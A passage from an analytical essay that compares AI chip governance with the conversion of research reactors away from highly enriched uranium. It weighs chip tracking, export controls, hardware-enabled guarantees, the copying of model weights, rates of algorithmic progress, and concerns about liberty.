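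Governments can also demand information that satellites cannot supply. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly energy survey of datacenters of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A megawatt can run very roughly 800 H100s, not counting power for cooling, so the survey would cover clusters as small as those MIRI is unsure could be found. But the agency wants data on power use and would not count chips.

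For small clusters, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and police work. MIRI also proposes that governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case buyers assemble loose chips into a cluster. It does not propose registering every chip, because it expects few to remain loose once countries have catalogued their clusters.

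Smuggling can easily leave sales records wrong about where chips are. In 2025 about $1 billion of Nvidia's banned B200 chips reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by Gizmodo. That sum would buy 2,000 sets of 16 H100s at the price MIRI gives. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

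In late November 2026 the US government was still trying to establish whether Nvidia's latest chips had reached China. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that export policy "has to be tightened up" if they had, but announced no new rule (Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026)).

These cases are strong evidence against relying on exporters' paperwork, but weaker evidence against MIRI's agreement or Plan A, under which China would help look for the chips instead of benefiting from their arrival. China's help is also the most doubtful part of both proposals. MIRI's researchers warn that a government could undermine its own search, and they rely on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections to detect this.

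### What rules already exist?

Existing American controls mostly follow chips across borders. In January 2026 the Trump administration attached conditions to the sale of certain AI chips to China. As Astral Codex Ten describes them, chipmakers must:

- check their customers' identities to the standard that banks use, and show that those customers check their own customers in the same way;
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government;
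- certify the physical security of their customers' customers, to prevent theft of the chips;
- send the chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than reported.

These conditions partly overlap with Plan A's, including on the identity of buyers and the security of datacenters. But apart from the laboratory test, they depend largely on certificates that sellers collect, whereas Plan A would send inspectors. In June 2026 the Commerce Department said it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

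The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By 18 November, negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

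The bill allows several methods of verification, including inspections, company statements and "ping" location checks. A ping check times a signal between the chip and a computer at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reported his account in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

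Nvidia has since announced location checks for AI cloud companies outside the United States, without giving a start date. Its tracking tool covers 100,000 processors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)). That is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left the country, but not whether it is in a declared datacenter or in a warehouse across town, which MIRI's inspectors would need to know.

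Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that the bill makes inspections optional and calls only for "periodic" ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The bill also applies only to chips exported to other countries or transferred within them, so it would not create a register of the very large stock of chips in the United States.

American policy on chip exports has also been unsteady. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which it had previously allowed, then reversed itself in July. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings, a think tank. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that recent policy and enforcement had not been enough to keep the American lead in computing power. A deal in which each country relies on the other's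 controls would need more stable rules.

Some of the people who wrote Plan A now suggest starting with domestic rules. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. As a first step, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. This would not require moving any chips. But Lifland notes that a company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so even this scheme depends on auditors knowing about all the chips a company can use.

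## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it break?

### What uranium and AI chips share

Uranium and AI chips are both physical goods that inspectors can count and few organisations can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the two production chains. Miners turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and datacenters use the chips to train models of varying ability. Every stage is slow and expensive, which gives governments time to monitor the process and places to do it.

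AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules, controls a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't find them with the detectors they use for uranium.

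Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and not to the uranium itself. The reactor programme took away the dangerous product, which for AI chips would be the trained model. Gathering chips is therefore closer to putting a country's centrifuges under inspection. Such inspection is still useful, because enrichment capacity largely determines "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb.

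A comparison can also be useful where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself valuable.

### Is there an LEU for AI?

LEU fuel let most research reactors carry on with their work. Chip owners would want a similar assurance before giving anything up.

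Remote access is already a good substitute for owning AI chips for most users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote cloud access instead. But switching to low-enriched uranium made the material itself less dangerous, whereas cloud access leaves the chips as powerful as before, so safety would depend on the people monitoring the datacenter.

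A chip that did ordinary work but blocked forbidden training runs would be closer to LEU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several designs. In one, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a second processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, monitors its instructions and data, and counts its operations. If somebody breaks the seal, the device erases its secret keys or blows tiny fuses that disable the chip. Another design scatters small locks across the chip, each of which stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

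Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that physical inspection, power monitoring and export controls are usable now. Treaty inspectors would most need on-chip counts of operations, proof of what a training run did and built-in off-switches, but these all require more research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that getting them into wide enough use would take another four years. If the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, chips with these features would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

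The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) was more optimistic, expecting compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, projects to build this hardware received about $4 million in November 2024 and have given a successful demonstration. Congress recently gave $143.2 million in one year to the budget line that includes reactor conversion, so slow progress on chips may be partly due to low spending.

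The chips would not have to be unbreakable. Ansari thinks it is enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, which is also how the IAEA works. A government laboratory could rewire a chip with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips is impractical. A bigger worry is a factory that builds in a weakness from the start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory slips in *n* compromised chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

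1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

Inspecting a random 0.1% of chips would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1.6% chance if there were 16. Sampling is therefore a fair defence against a large secret training cluster but a poor one against theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device may be enough. Older chips without the new protections would also need separate tracking. For at least the next five years, then, the realistic substitute for having chips on site is remote access to them.

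### Models can be copied

The comparison breaks down for model weights because, unlike HEU, they can be copied. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a government that had erased every copy of a model could not prove it to a rival.

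Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett writes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, which could fall within MIRI's 16-chip limit. Nuclear knowledge spreads easily too, but a group with a bomb design still has to find the uranium. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, because someone with moderate expertise can use them and skip the expensive training. Securing HEU would have achieved much less if one stolen batch could be copied for every terrorist group, as stolen weights could be.

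The best reply is that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because concentrating chips can prevent a training run but cannot recall the model it produces. The number of chips someone has also limits how many copies of a stolen model they can run at once. That limit helps if the danger comes from using AI on a huge scale, but not if one copy is enough to help design a weapon.

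In 2026 Astral Codex Ten expected openly released models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held, so there may be little time left to act first. The US government had temporarily banned Fable because it feared that hackers and terrorists would use it. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not track down existing ones.

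A company's private model weights can also leak. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Datacenters that concentrate chips would have to protect the models stored there as well as the chips.

### The threshold moves

The amount of HEU needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. The computing needed for a given AI ability does, because developers find better training methods and better data. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls threefold a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would then achieve what today takes

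10^24 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Threefold a year is probably too low. In February 2026, Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, put the current rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be sixtyfold, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold, but it holds the data and model size fixed and so leaves out gains from better data.

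The choice of rate greatly affects how long a limit of 10^24 FLOP would last. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the last column of the table shows roughly when a permitted run could match today's frontier models.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Estimate from | Size of run today that a 10^24 FLOP run would match in two years | Years until a 10^24 FLOP run matches one of 10^26 today |
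|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 |

These rates come from years when developers kept building bigger clusters, and progress might be slower under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers confined to small runs would have missed much of that benefit. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a lasting limit on computing might push researchers towards methods that make better use of small runs. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

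MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Without such restrictions, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to keep falling to give the same assurance. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about two after two years. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would drop below a single chip in that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

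Their draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which is few enough for governments to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

The biggest difference between MIRI's plan and the uranium effort is that MIRI's agreement depends on scientists not inventing better training methods, whereas reactor conversion needed them to invent better fuels. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that governments could use verification of research limits to do harm, and that publishing the verification methods could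 help people evade them.

### Chips are worth far more, and there are more every year

Civilian HEU was a small stock that owners seldom traded, whereas AI chips are at the centre of a booming industry. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At its third-quarter rate, the company spends more in a day and a half than Congress gave the conversion budget line for a whole year. Governments could win over a reactor's owner with new fuel or a better facility, but they could not buy out the owners of AI chips.

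Under consolidation, owners of large datacenters would keep their chips and accept inspectors. They would lose more from limits on how they may use the chips. MIRI's halt would give up the more capable models that investors are paying for, whereas reactor operators only had to accept fuel that did much the same job.

Chips also lose their value quickly. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30% a year, so computing that costs $100 today would cost about $17 in five years. As owners replace old chips, new ones come to make up most of the stock, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track because so few factories make them. But an old chip can still do as many operations as when it was new, and better training methods make each operation more useful. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their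 share of the total. An unmonitored stockpile of old chips could therefore become more dangerous even as its resale price falls.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI's closest equivalent is chips. But smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. More efficient methods also reduce the need for top chips, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. The article adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

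The argument is strong against attempts to stop today's AI abilities from spreading, but weaker when applied to the most advanced models. The $1 billion of chips that reportedly reached China in three months of 2025 is about a tenth of what Anthropic now spends in a quarter. The article suggested that top chips might stop mattering if ever-larger training runs failed to bring breakthroughs, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. China's ability to make its own chips is mainly a problem for export controls, because under MIRI's agreement or Plan A, inspectors would visit Chinese factories too.

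### Who controls the remaining sites?

Fewer datacenters are easier to inspect and, if an agreement collapses, easier to disable. But a list of sites helps attackers as well as inspectors, and a strike on a large datacenter would cut off everyone who depends on it for ordinary work.

The host government could also seize the chips. Blended-down HEU has to be enriched again before it can be used in a bomb, but a seized datacenter is ready for training immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter a seizure. Military datacenters are another gap. Barnett expects that states may refuse to open them to inspectors,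 much as they kept military HEU out of the conversion effort.

Countries without large datacenters have their own reasons for suspicion, because off-switches in chips would give most of the power to the states that produce them, chiefly the United States. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Hatz recalls the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. One remedy would be to require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

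Critics of strict chip controls also see a threat to liberty. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control it without watching what people do with their electricity. AI chips have many uses, so checking for forbidden ones means inspecting the work of many companies and individuals. Whoever ran the system would hold great power, and where democracy is already weakening, they might never give it up.

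Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the way Plan A would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can see. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not created a police state. The post's guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory nuisance.

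The post acknowledges drawbacks, including the ban on new open-weight models and a possible tax or cap on consumer electronics if production were heading for about twice today's level. Plan A is meant to spread power by making companies publish their methods and giving middle-sized countries a share of the chips. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. But the post warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open models and drop the measures that spread power.

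This is a good defence of Plan A's rules for factories and large datacenters. It is a weaker defence of MIRI's agreement, which covers clusters as small as 16 chips and keeps track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse those powers, but answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That will persuade readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but few others.

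Sastry and colleagues would protect liberty by leaving small-scale computing alone. They accept that unmonitored hardware would then support a growing number of risky abilities. In their view, controls on large clusters would mainly give society time, which it would have to use to build defences.
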